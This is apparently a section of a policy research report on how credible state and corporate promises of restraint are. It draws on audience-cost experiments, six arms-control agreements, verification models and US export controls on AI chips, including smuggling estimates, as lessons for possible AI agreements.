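Fearon used the term "audience cost" for the penalty that a leader's own public imposes. Tomz tested whether this penalty exists in a survey experiment published in 2007. More than a thousand Americans read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. Some read that the president had stayed out from the start, and others that the president had threatened to intervene and then stayed out. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in 2012 that presidents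 could greatly reduce the penalty by explaining that new information had changed their minds. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger showed in 2016 that Tomz's comparison combines disapproval of backing down with some people's disapproval of making the threat at all.

Historians have had more trouble finding audience costs in real crises. Marc Trachtenberg examined a series of confrontations between great powers and found little sign that audience costs decided the outcome. But this evidence has its own selection problem. If leaders expect a heavy penalty for backing down, they will avoid threats they might have to abandon, and researchers will rarely see the penalty imposed.

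Leaders also seem to lose some support when they break agreements. According to earlier work discussed in *Reneging on alliances* (Xu, Quek and Souva, 2023), democratic leaders face a backlash at home if they abandon an alliance. But voters may not notice every breach, and governments can influence how the public sees one. Morse and Pratt (2022) argue in *Strategies of Contestation* that leaders choose their response to an alleged violation of international law to protect a particular part of their image, such as their morality or competence.

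Most of these experiments concern leaders who promised to act and then did nothing, but a government that breaks a promise of restraint acts after promising not to. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Jack Levy and colleagues, 2015) compared the two. Participants punished a president less for sending troops after promising to stay out of a conflict than for staying out after threatening to intervene. If voters react to AI in the same way, a government that promised to hold back and then raced ahead would lose less support at home than the standard experiments suggest.

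## What does arms control show about promises kept under temptation?

Arms-control treaties resemble promises about AI more closely than alliances or loans do, because each side agrees to give up something that would make it stronger. The treaties also differ widely in how much of each other's conduct the parties can see. The table compares six agreements.

| Agreement | What states promised | Temptation to break it | What others could observe | What happened |
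|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Not to make or keep biological weapons | High for the Soviet Union, which hoped to engineer deadlier germs | Very little, with no inspections | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | No land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Low at first, higher once China had many such missiles | A great deal until inspections ended in 2001 | Both sides destroyed their missiles, but the treaty ended in 2019 |
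| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | To declare and destroy all chemical weapons | Low for most owners, high for Syria in its civil war | Declared sites, but rarely hidden ones | Members destroyed all declared stocks, but Syria kept and used some weapons |
| Budapest Memorandum, 1994 | Russia, the United States and Britain would respect Ukraine's borders | High for Russia by 2014 | Everything that mattered | Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded in 2022 |
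| Landmine ban, 1997 | Not to use or keep anti-personnel mines | Low for Russia's neighbours until 2022 | Reports on destroyed stocks | Five of those neighbours decided to leave in 2025 |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Iran would limit its nuclear work and others would lift sanctions | High for an American president who had campaigned against the deal | Iran's nuclear sites and all American sanctions | The United States left in 2018 |

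### A breach that nobody could inspect

Britain's draft of the Biological Weapons Convention banned research and provided for on-site checks. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. At the end of 1971, a few months before signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists, in *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, describes the result as by far the largest programme of its kind.

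Outsiders had an early warning in 1979, when anthrax killed more than 60 people near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and some Western scientists found this plausible. The strongest evidence came a decade later, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain. The American and British governments protested in May 1990. According to slides from the University of Maryland (2019), Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior official in the programme, then took a draft denial to the deputy foreign minister, who told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true." President Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992, but later Russian officials lied about it again, according to an account from NDU Press (2016).

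The Soviet Union faced surprisingly few consequences for this breach at the time. American and British leaders raised the matter mostly in private, partly because they wanted other agreements with Mikhail Gorbachev. President George H. W. Bush signed the START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons in July 1991, more than a year after the protest. Sceptics of arms control at the think tank NIPP (2026) complain that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. But START included extensive inspections, so the United States did not have to rely on Soviet assurances.

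Until 1979 the Soviet Union appeared to comply with the Biological Weapons Convention. Observers could learn almost nothing from this, because a state that had cheated from the start would have looked the same. In the 1990s governments tried to fix this problem by negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would put biodefence and commercial secrets at risk without catching determined cheats.

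### Destroying what states admit to having

The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. On 7 July 2023 the United States destroyed its last declared chemical munition, and the OPCW (2023) confirmed that no declared stocks remained in any member state. VOA reported that this was the first time an international body had verified the destruction of an entire category of declared weapons of mass destruction. The work took the United States more than 30 years. The United States and Russia both missed a final deadline in 2012, but inspectors could see that they were making progress, so other members had little reason to treat the delay as cheating.

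This success is weaker evidence of restraint than it appears. Destroying the stocks was expensive, but countries with modern air forces and nuclear weapons had little military use for ageing gas shells. The inspectors also confirmed only the destruction of declared stocks, and The Journal noted that some states are believed to keep secret reserves. The OPCW certified in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stock. Less than six months later, Britain accused Russian agents of using a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Russia denied the accusation.

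Syria faced a much stronger temptation, because Bashar al-Assad's government was fighting a civil war that it might lose. Syria joined the convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people and the United States had threatened air strikes. The government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and let foreign teams remove them, but international investigators later held it responsible for several further chemical attacks, including one with sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. The United States responded with missile strikes in 2017 and again, with Britain and France, in 2018. The convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. After Assad fell in December 2024, inspectors estimated that more than 100 sites might have been connected with chemical weapons, several times as many as his government had declared.

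The Syrian agreement still did some good, since Assad's forces could not use the chemicals that had left the country. But Assad's promise, made to avoid an attack, became less reliable as the threat of attack receded and the war went on.

### The rise and fall of the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty's negotiators had to find a way to inspect truck-mounted missiles that could be hidden from satellites. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) traces how they did it. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept such inspections either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial methods. From 1986 the United States proposed much narrower access, centred on a single production site. A sensor there would show whether a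 missile leaving the factory was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that their military was resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty by 1991, and inspections continued until 2001. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. According to American intelligence, Russia tested it at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed, and at short range from a mobile one. By combining these tests, Russia was able to develop a long-range missile that could be fired from a mobile launcher. It isn't clear that the old inspections would have caught this.

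The United States announced the violation in 2014. Russia at first denied having such a missile, then acknowledged the 9M729 but said its range was under 500 kilometres. It also accused the United States of placing launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles. Neither side persuaded the other. The United States left the treaty in August 2019 and tested a missile of the formerly banned range within three weeks.

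The treaty lasted about three decades, but by the end its value to both parties had fallen. China had never signed and had built many missiles of the banned type, which gave American planners a reason to want some of their own. The alleged Russian breach gave the United States a strong justification for leaving, but it wasn't the only reason the treaty ended. Russia promised not to be the first to deploy such missiles in Europe or Asia, then dropped this restraint in August 2025, citing American deployments.

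### Why is strong inspection so hard to agree on?

States sign few arms treaties, even though good enough inspections should remove the need to trust each other. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because an inspection that would reveal cheating may also reveal how to defeat the country being inspected. An inspector who checks a base for banned weapons, for example, may also learn where its defences are weak.

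In their model, one state can arm secretly, while the other watches and can respond with an arms race or war. Let λ be the chance that a secret effort succeeds in one period, and τ the chance that the other state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is how much more a deal is worth to the two states together than a conflict. G is how much better off a successful cheat would be than one who was caught, k is the cost of trying, and d is the discount factor. When inspections reveal nothing except cheating, a deal can deter it if

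d[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ dλG − k

The left side is the most the cheat can expect to lose when the deal ends, and the right side is what it expects to gain from arming. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.

The security requirement limits how much an inspector may learn. If inspections improve the inspecting state's military prospects too much, that state will gain more by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the deal.

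Suppose lasting peace is worth 100 to the two states together. A conflict would give the inspecting state 50 and the other state 40, but the other state would get 80 if it had succeeded in arming secretly. If trying to arm secretly lowers its payoff by 1 and d is 0.99, the two requirements give these limits.

| Chance that secret arming succeeds in one period | Lowest chance of detection that deters it | Highest conflict payoff the inspecting state can have without the deal failing |
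|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 57 |
| 20% | 62% | 53 |

When cheating can succeed faster, inspectors need to see more, but there is less that states can safely let them learn. Without this conflict between transparency and security, a deal is always possible in the model, however strong the temptation, because states could make inspections intrusive enough.

Coe and Vaynman find the same tension in arms control between the two world wars. The great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They could not agree to limit armies and air forces, which they could expand quickly by converting civilian factories and recalling former conscripts. France insisted on inspections. Britain resisted because its stocks of war material had fallen so low that it relied on other countries not knowing about the shortage.

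Iraq is an unusual case because it had largely stopped cheating but nobody believed it. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to revive them once sanctions ended. It still kept inspectors out of Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the agency that protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and because Iraq had concealed its programmes so well before, they were not reassured when inspectors found none. The inspecting side therefore needed a good reputation too, because it had to convince Iraq that it would use what it learned only to check for weapons.

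Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that politicians object to arms treaties largely because neither side will accept inspections strong enough to reassure them. However, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, gives politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's summary, the uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can create an opportunity for an agreement. The trade-off between transparency and security also seems better at explaining which treaties states sign than why they leave them. Germany and Japan abandoned the naval limits after political changes at home, although warships had become no harder to count.

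### How far does the argument apply to AI?

*The Manhattan Trap* applies this argument to AI using Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They consider how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely a country's economy and armed forces use it. AI in general does badly on both counts, so inspectors would struggle to separate military from civilian systems and would see much that was unrelated to the inspection.

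The paper presents a narrow ban on developing superintelligence as more promising. Such development would currently require the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and states could keep those sites separate from military computing. The paper notes that inspections would become harder if developers could spread training across many places or train with much less computing power. Separating this work from ordinary business may also be harder than the paper suggests, because a lab can use the same chips to serve customers and to train stronger models.

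Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a verified pause between two countries. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheated would need less and less time to reach the frozen frontier. In the paper's illustrative example, the weaker country would need 12 months at the start but less than 6 after two years. The other country then has less time to respond, and both must pay for closer monitoring. The agreement can hold for about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much, but the agreement cannot hold at all if monitoring costs twice as much.

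Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the military secrets it might expose. Coe and Vaynman consider that exposure the decisive drawback, so the 19 months are probably optimistic in this respect. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) draws a parallel with the Biological Weapons Convention and warns that limits on military AI may provide little security without credible verification.

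### Promises abandoned in full view

Better monitoring could not have saved the Iran nuclear deal. The International Atomic Energy Agency had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits when President Donald Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Trump argued that the deal was too weak because important limits would expire and it did not cover Iran's missiles. The agreement was not a treaty, and the American negotiators could not bind later administrations to it. In 2015, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen".

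Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then exceeded them in stages. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, above the deal's limit of 3.67 percent. When the two countries negotiated over reviving the deal in 2021 and 2022, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave again. President Joe Biden's officials said they could not legally give one. The lack of a guarantee made agreement harder, but the talks also stalled over sanctions and an unfinished investigation of Iran's past nuclear work.

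There is less evidence that the withdrawal damaged American bargaining elsewhere. Kim Jong Un met Trump in Singapore only five weeks later, although some critics had predicted that North Korea would refuse to deal with him. But attending a summit is a much smaller concession than giving up nuclear weapons, and the two leaders never agreed on how North Korea would disarm.

The Budapest Memorandum failed even though everyone could see whether Russia was complying. Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory after the Soviet Union broke up, though Moscow kept operational control of them. By 1996, Ukraine had sent them to Russia. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Once Russia had the warheads, the exchange gave it no further reason to keep its promises. Vladimir Putin argued in 2014 that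 the revolution in Kyiv had in effect created a new state, with which Russia had signed no binding documents.

Russia suffered sanctions and lost its place in the G8 after taking Crimea, but governments would probably have punished the seizure of territory even without the Budapest Memorandum. The broken promise had a clearer effect on Ukraine's later bargaining. In December 2024 Ukraine's foreign ministry cited the "bitter experience" of Budapest when it ruled out any substitute for full NATO membership. The United States and Britain also lost some of Ukraine's trust, although they had never promised to fight for Ukraine. The English text uses the phrase security "assurances", but the Ukrainian text uses a word that means guarantees. A government that makes a vague promise can therefore lose some trust even if it does everything the promise strictly requires.

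Poland, Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania acted more openly in 2025, when they decided to leave the landmine ban, citing the growing threat from Russia, which had never joined. The convention lets a member leave after giving six months' notice and explaining why, unless the member is at war when the notice runs out. The five withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine, which was already at war, instead said it was suspending the convention, although the text does not provide for suspension.

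These withdrawals weaken the ban, but they differ from the Soviet defection because the five states used a right that other members had accepted and gave them advance notice. Their earlier promise also had lasting effects. Finland, for example, had destroyed about a million mines and could not restore them by leaving. Norway, another neighbour of Russia, stayed in and criticised Finland's decision. It is too early to know whether other states will trust the five less, and their NATO allies may value a stronger defence more than a perfect record on mines.

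These cases suggest that a promise of restraint is less reliable when its maker's security depends on a rival that has not made the same promise. The American withdrawal from the INF Treaty fits this pattern because the treaty did not bind China. But Norway's decision shows that governments facing a similar threat can choose differently.

### What has happened since New START expired?

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. On-site inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would respect the limits. In September 2025, Russia proposed that both sides keep to the central limits for a year after the treaty ended, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

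Trump had called the proposal a "good idea", but the United States had not formally replied by then, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). Trump said he wanted a better treaty, and American officials wanted it to cover Russia's tactical weapons and China's growing arsenal. One official pointed out that the United States had warheads in reserve that it could deploy. Six days after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said his country would respect the limits "only as long as" the United States did.

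Mamrov (2026), writing for Russian state media, reported that Russia's ambassador Gennady Gatilov complained in July that Washington was ready to use its reserve capacity and convert some aircraft back to carrying nuclear weapons. Gatilov also said that Washington was not yet talking of a direct increase in warheads. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reports that American defence officials outlined plans in September for tactical weapons, which New START never limited. The same month, the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026).

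The American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps towards limits in their joint statement. In the association's December editorial, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball called the statement useful but "woefully insufficient" and noted that arms-control negotiations had still not begun.

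Russia's conditional promise has so far been fairly easy to keep, because Russia has had little need to exceed the limits while the United States remains within them. Neither government can easily check for a breach, since satellites can count missile silos and submarines but not the warheads inside a missile. The Federation of American Scientists, in *The Aftermath*, expected both countries to assume the worst, and warned that each could load many more warheads onto its existing missiles relatively quickly.

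### What is missing from the record?

The six agreements are too few for firm conclusions, and they are not independent. Russia or the Soviet Union took part in five, and its behaviour influenced the withdrawals from the sixth, the landmine ban. Treating each agreement as a separate test would partly mean counting the same few governments' habits and rivalries several times.

It is also hard to tell why a state complied. The United States may have destroyed its chemical weapons because it had promised to, because they were useless, or because leaking munitions endangered people living nearby. Reputation could have contributed in each case without being decisive. The best evidence would come from a state that badly wanted a weapon, could have built it secretly, and held back. But outsiders would rarely recognise such a case, because they would not see that the state could have built the weapon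 or that it had chosen not to.

Hidden breaches make promises look more reliable than they are. If states broke 20 of every 100 promises and outsiders discovered half the breaches, the record would show 90 percent compliance. The error is probably largest for treaties without inspectors, so a badly monitored treaty can look more successful than a well-monitored one. Without Pasechnik's defection and the Soviet collapse, many people might still consider the Biological Weapons Convention a success.

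The record also leaves out promises states were never willing to make. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control and giving up its bombs once inspections were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the negotiations failed. No country has yet had to keep a promise to give up a monopoly on such a powerful technology.

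## What do export controls show about the credibility of governments and firms?

Rivals agree to restrain themselves under an arms treaty, whereas under export controls one country or a group of countries refuses to sell something to a rival, and the rival's money tempts them to break that promise. A control works only if people trust the government behind it, its allies and its exporters. The government has to convince others that it will keep refusing when a sale becomes lucrative or useful in a negotiation. Its allies have to show that their companies won't take the business it turned down, and exporters have to show that their goods go to the destinations listed in the paperwork. Doubt about any one of them tends to spread to the others. For example, an ally that expects the controlling government to give way has little reason to make its own companies lose sales in the meantime.

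### CoCom and the Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, coordinated Western limits on sales to the Soviet bloc from 1950 to 1994. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes it as a "gentlemen's agreement" without a treaty. Members had to agree unanimously to embargo an item or allow an exception, but each enforced the rules at home, and CoCom could not punish anyone. The temptation to sell also differed between members. Trade with the East made up 1.7 percent of American exports but 2 to 6 percent of the trade of the larger European countries.

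A case from 1976 shows how evading export controls affected trust. The Cyril Bath Company, an American toolmaker, wanted to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The American government refused, then changed its mind because the Soviet Union could buy similar presses from France. French firms had been selling them without asking CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated export controls. CoCom still refused the American company an exception, because France never admitted to the sales. According to Wrubel, the United States overlooked such evasions for years because it feared that pressing its allies would destroy CoCom.

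In 1980 the Soviet Union looked for machines that could cut quieter propellers for its submarines. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company about half owned by Toshiba Corporation, agreed to supply four for $17.4 million. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) explains that they could cut along nine axes at once, while CoCom banned sales of machines with three or more. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that the machines had two. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computers that controlled them and also misdescribed what it was selling. Two years later, Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four five-axis machines for another $10.7 million and called them drilling machines.

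Licensing officials did not catch the deception. Japanese officials said that an employee of the trading firm behind the deal had exposed it in a letter to CoCom, while Pentagon officials said they had pieced it together from other clues. The public learned of it in April 1987, six years after the first contract. Lawyers Toshiba hired to investigate told The Christian Science Monitor that the sales had been authorised "at the highest level of Toshiba Machine Corporation".

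Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which cost it an estimated $100 million or more. The two top executives of Toshiba Corporation resigned, although their subsidiary had made the sale. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reported that a Tokyo court found Toshiba Machine and two of its executives guilty in 1988, but the fine was only 2 million yen (about $16,000). The US Congress then banned imports from Toshiba Machine for three years. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading arm and charged its manager.

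The two orders came to $28.1 million. If the lost exports were about as profitable per dollar as these orders, the Japanese ban alone should have deterred anyone who thought the chance of getting caught was above 28 percent. The managers may have thought it was lower, or they may have expected a milder punishment, since governments had left earlier evasions unpunished. Estimates of the damage to Western security ran from $1 billion to $100 billion, and American officials gave conflicting accounts of whether Soviet propellers had become quieter before or after the sale.

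The scandal made CoCom more credible for a time. Japan raised the maximum prison term for violations from three years to five and planned to increase its licensing inspectors from 34 to 80. A document the CIA later released argued against mandatory trade sanctions because better enforcement by Japan and Norway would do more good. It was probably right about enforcement, but the allies made these improvements while Congress was threatening to shut Toshiba out of the American market.

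### How the American limits on AI chips moved

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, has since changed them repeatedly.

| Date | What the United States did | Best Nvidia AI chip that China could legally buy |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips | A800, then H800 |
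| October 2023 | Restricted powerful chips however fast they exchanged data | H20 |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | Nothing comparable |
| August 2025 | Allowed the H20 in return for 15 percent of the revenue | H20 |
| January 2026 | Began considering licences for the H200, with a 25 percent tariff | H200 |
| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries | H200, though Nvidia had stopped shipping it |

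Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, responded to the first rule with the A800 and H800. Their connections to other chips were slowed to fall just under the limit, but their computing power was almost unchanged. After the second rule it designed the H20, which had about 15 percent of the computing power of its H100 but faster memory, which helps when a model is answering users. In December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around the limit to enable Chinese AI, she would control it "the very next day", but the H20 stayed on sale for more than a year after that.

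When the Trump administration restricted exports of the H20 to China in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. Three months later the administration said it would grant licences, and in August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of the revenue from these sales. His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, defended the sales by saying that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. But in December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the computing power of the H20. On the same day, the Justice Department announced a prosecution for smuggling H100s and H200s to China, and described such chips as vital to national security.

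The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for H200 licences with case-by-case review. Exports to China could not exceed half of American sales of the same chip, and an independent American laboratory had to test each shipment. The testing also gave the government a way to collect its share. The constitution forbids taxes on exports, but most of these chips come from Taiwan and would owe a 25 percent tariff when they entered the United States for testing, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains.

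Some reports suggest that the safeguards were weaker in practice. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that the department had cleared a Beijing company with an empty office and ties to a blacklisted firm. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026, then stopped shipping them without explaining why (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

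The latest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 and addresses chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 760 H200s. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on, and it threatens penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. It formally repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system published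 in January 2025 and never enforced.

### Does selling one exception weaken the next control?

Critics of the H20 and H200 decisions argue that if a government sells an exception to a security control, others will conclude that its later controls are for sale too. This follows from the reputation models if observers are unsure whether the government restricts chips only for security or uses the restrictions to bargain.

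Suppose, for illustration, that observers see a 60 percent chance that a government is security-minded and a 40 percent chance that it uses export controls to bargain. Even a security-minded government might relax a control because technology had moved on. If it would do so 20 percent of the time, and a bargaining government 80 percent, then a relaxation lowers the observers' estimate that the government is security-minded to 27 percent. If the government also demands a payment, which a security-minded government would do in half of such cases and a bargaining government in all of them, the estimate falls to 16 percent. The payment matters because taking 15 percent of the price doesn't change whether a chip is safe to sell.

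The administration has a serious case for flexibility. Kessler argued in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement in January that controls "should evolve with changes in technology" and that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen American technology. Officials and Nvidia have also argued that Chinese developers who cannot buy American chips will buy from Huawei and help it improve. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". A fixed limit becomes outdated as better chips appear, and refusing to change it would be a poor way to demonstrate principle. A government that wanted to keep its reputation could state in advance when it would raise the limit, for instance once a Chinese firm was selling a comparable chip in large numbers.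 The administration gave its reasons only after its decisions, and they changed between the H20 and the H200.

Later events only partly fit the critics' prediction. After the H20 deal, the Financial Times reported that Chinese negotiators wanted relief from controls on high-bandwidth memory, another component of AI chips. They had raised this in earlier talks, so the deal can't be the whole cause. Four months later the United States agreed to allow exports of a much better chip, so anyone who had inferred from the H20 deal that the next limit was negotiable would have been right. But the administration continued to refuse licences for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. It also issued the November rule just before Trump met Xi Jinping. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) noted that Trump was preparing for talks at the time. A government that saw controls only as a means of bargaining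 might have offered to delay the rule.

The November rule is weaker evidence of resolve than its timing suggests, because Congress was already investigating chip smuggling and any administration would have been under pressure to act. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Agencies rarely credit others with their own rules, so this statement suggests that the officials who approved H200 sales were not the ones who wanted tighter limits. A data-centre operator in Malaysia deciding whether to drop its Chinese customers has to guess which group of officials will prevail.

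On balance, the sales probably lowered confidence in American limits on AI chips, but no one has measured what Chinese officials or allied governments believed before and after. The damage may be fairly narrow. By Downs and Jones's reasoning, observers should expect less from controls that face similar commercial pressure, but they have much less reason to doubt American controls on, say, nuclear equipment.

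Reversals in both directions also made the supply of American chips look unreliable. Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20 after the United States allowed its sale, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million of them in the following quarter. When the H200 became available, China required its own import licences, and James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that buyers had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. China had other reasons to do this, chiefly to support its own chipmakers. But a buyer who has seen the supply stop once without warning has good reason to pay more for a domestic chip, which undermines the argument that sales keep China dependent.

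### Will allies hold the same line?

The United States cannot by itself stop China from making advanced chips, because the machines for making them come largely from the Netherlands and Japan. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government has not let ASML sell them to China since 2019. In January 2023 both countries agreed to go further. Japan began restricting 23 kinds of equipment that July, and the Netherlands began restricting some of ASML's older machines in September.

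Allied governments promised to align their export controls later, which gave Chinese chipmakers time to stock up. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023, partly because customers rushed to take delivery. Dutch and Japanese firms broke no rule by selling in those months.

Allied governments also had more than one reason to follow Washington. The United States claims authority over foreign-made equipment that uses American technology, and in December 2024 it exempted Japan and the Netherlands from an extension of that authority because they had adequate controls of their own. Their alignment therefore shows that they expected American pressure to continue, not that they would keep their controls without it. That pressure becomes harder to justify if Washington is seen to sell exceptions to its own controls. A Dutch minister who has cost ASML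 billions in sales would have trouble explaining why Nvidia may pay to resume its own. CoCom had a similar problem in the Cyril Bath case, although that time the United States was the country complaining.

### China's rare-earth controls

China's record on export controls complicates the argument that trading a control away damages credibility. China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in motors, weapons and electronics. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China required export licences for seven of these metals and for the magnets that contain them. Car factories abroad ran short within weeks. In October, China announced much broader rules that would have covered foreign products with as little as 0.1 percent Chinese rare earths by value. After Trump and Xi met later that month, China suspended the October rules for a year,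 and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its blacklist to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

Both governments had described these measures as necessary for national security, and both traded them away within weeks. Yet few people concluded that China's threat was empty, because the shortages in the spring had already shown that it was able and willing to carry out such a threat.

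A control can be a refusal or a threat, and suspending it affects credibility differently in each case. A government that says it will never sell a product because the buyer would misuse it breaks its word if it later sells the product as part of a deal. But if it says it will withhold the product until the other side makes a concession, it keeps its word by resuming sales after the concession. China's rare-earth rules worked as threats, whatever the official explanation. The American chip controls began as a refusal, and the H20 and H200 deals made them look more like a threat. The deals may have strengthened the American position in trade talks while weakening the belief that Washington would deny China advanced computing no matter what China offered.

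### Complying with the letter and with the purpose

A firm can obey an export rule exactly and still defeat its purpose. The American government wanted to limit China's ability to train advanced AI models. Nvidia designed the H800 chip to stay below the first export limit, and could legally sell it to China until October 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, which came close to the best American models of late 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

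Nvidia can reasonably answer that the government chose and published the limit, and that a company can't be expected to enforce a stricter, unwritten one. If Nvidia had refused to sell the H800, a competitor might have sold something similar. But the redesigns showed the government that Nvidia would sell whatever any future rule allowed. A regulator that writes very good rules and updates them quickly can work with such a company, but it can't rely on the company to act on dangers the rules don't cover.

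A company that claims to have followed the letter of an export rule can still be penalized, as the hard-drive maker Seagate was. In 2020 the United States restricted sales to Huawei of foreign-made goods that relied on American technology. Seagate's two main competitors stopped selling to Huawei, but Seagate read the rule differently and went on to sell Huawei about $1.1 billion worth of drives. In 2023 it agreed to pay $300 million, the largest standalone penalty the Bureau of Industry and Security had imposed. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, pleaded guilty in 2025 and agreed to pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university through a front company.

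### How many chips get through?

Estimates of AI chip smuggling vary widely because researchers must infer the total from the deals that come to light. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, used public evidence to estimate that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times examined sales contracts and company filings, spoke to people involved, and put the trade at $1 billion or more in three months of 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis has since used its own data to estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip needs 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, that is roughly 750,000 to 1.1 million chips over several years.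 The estimates cover different periods and aren't directly comparable, but even the lowest implies that a great many sales went undetected.

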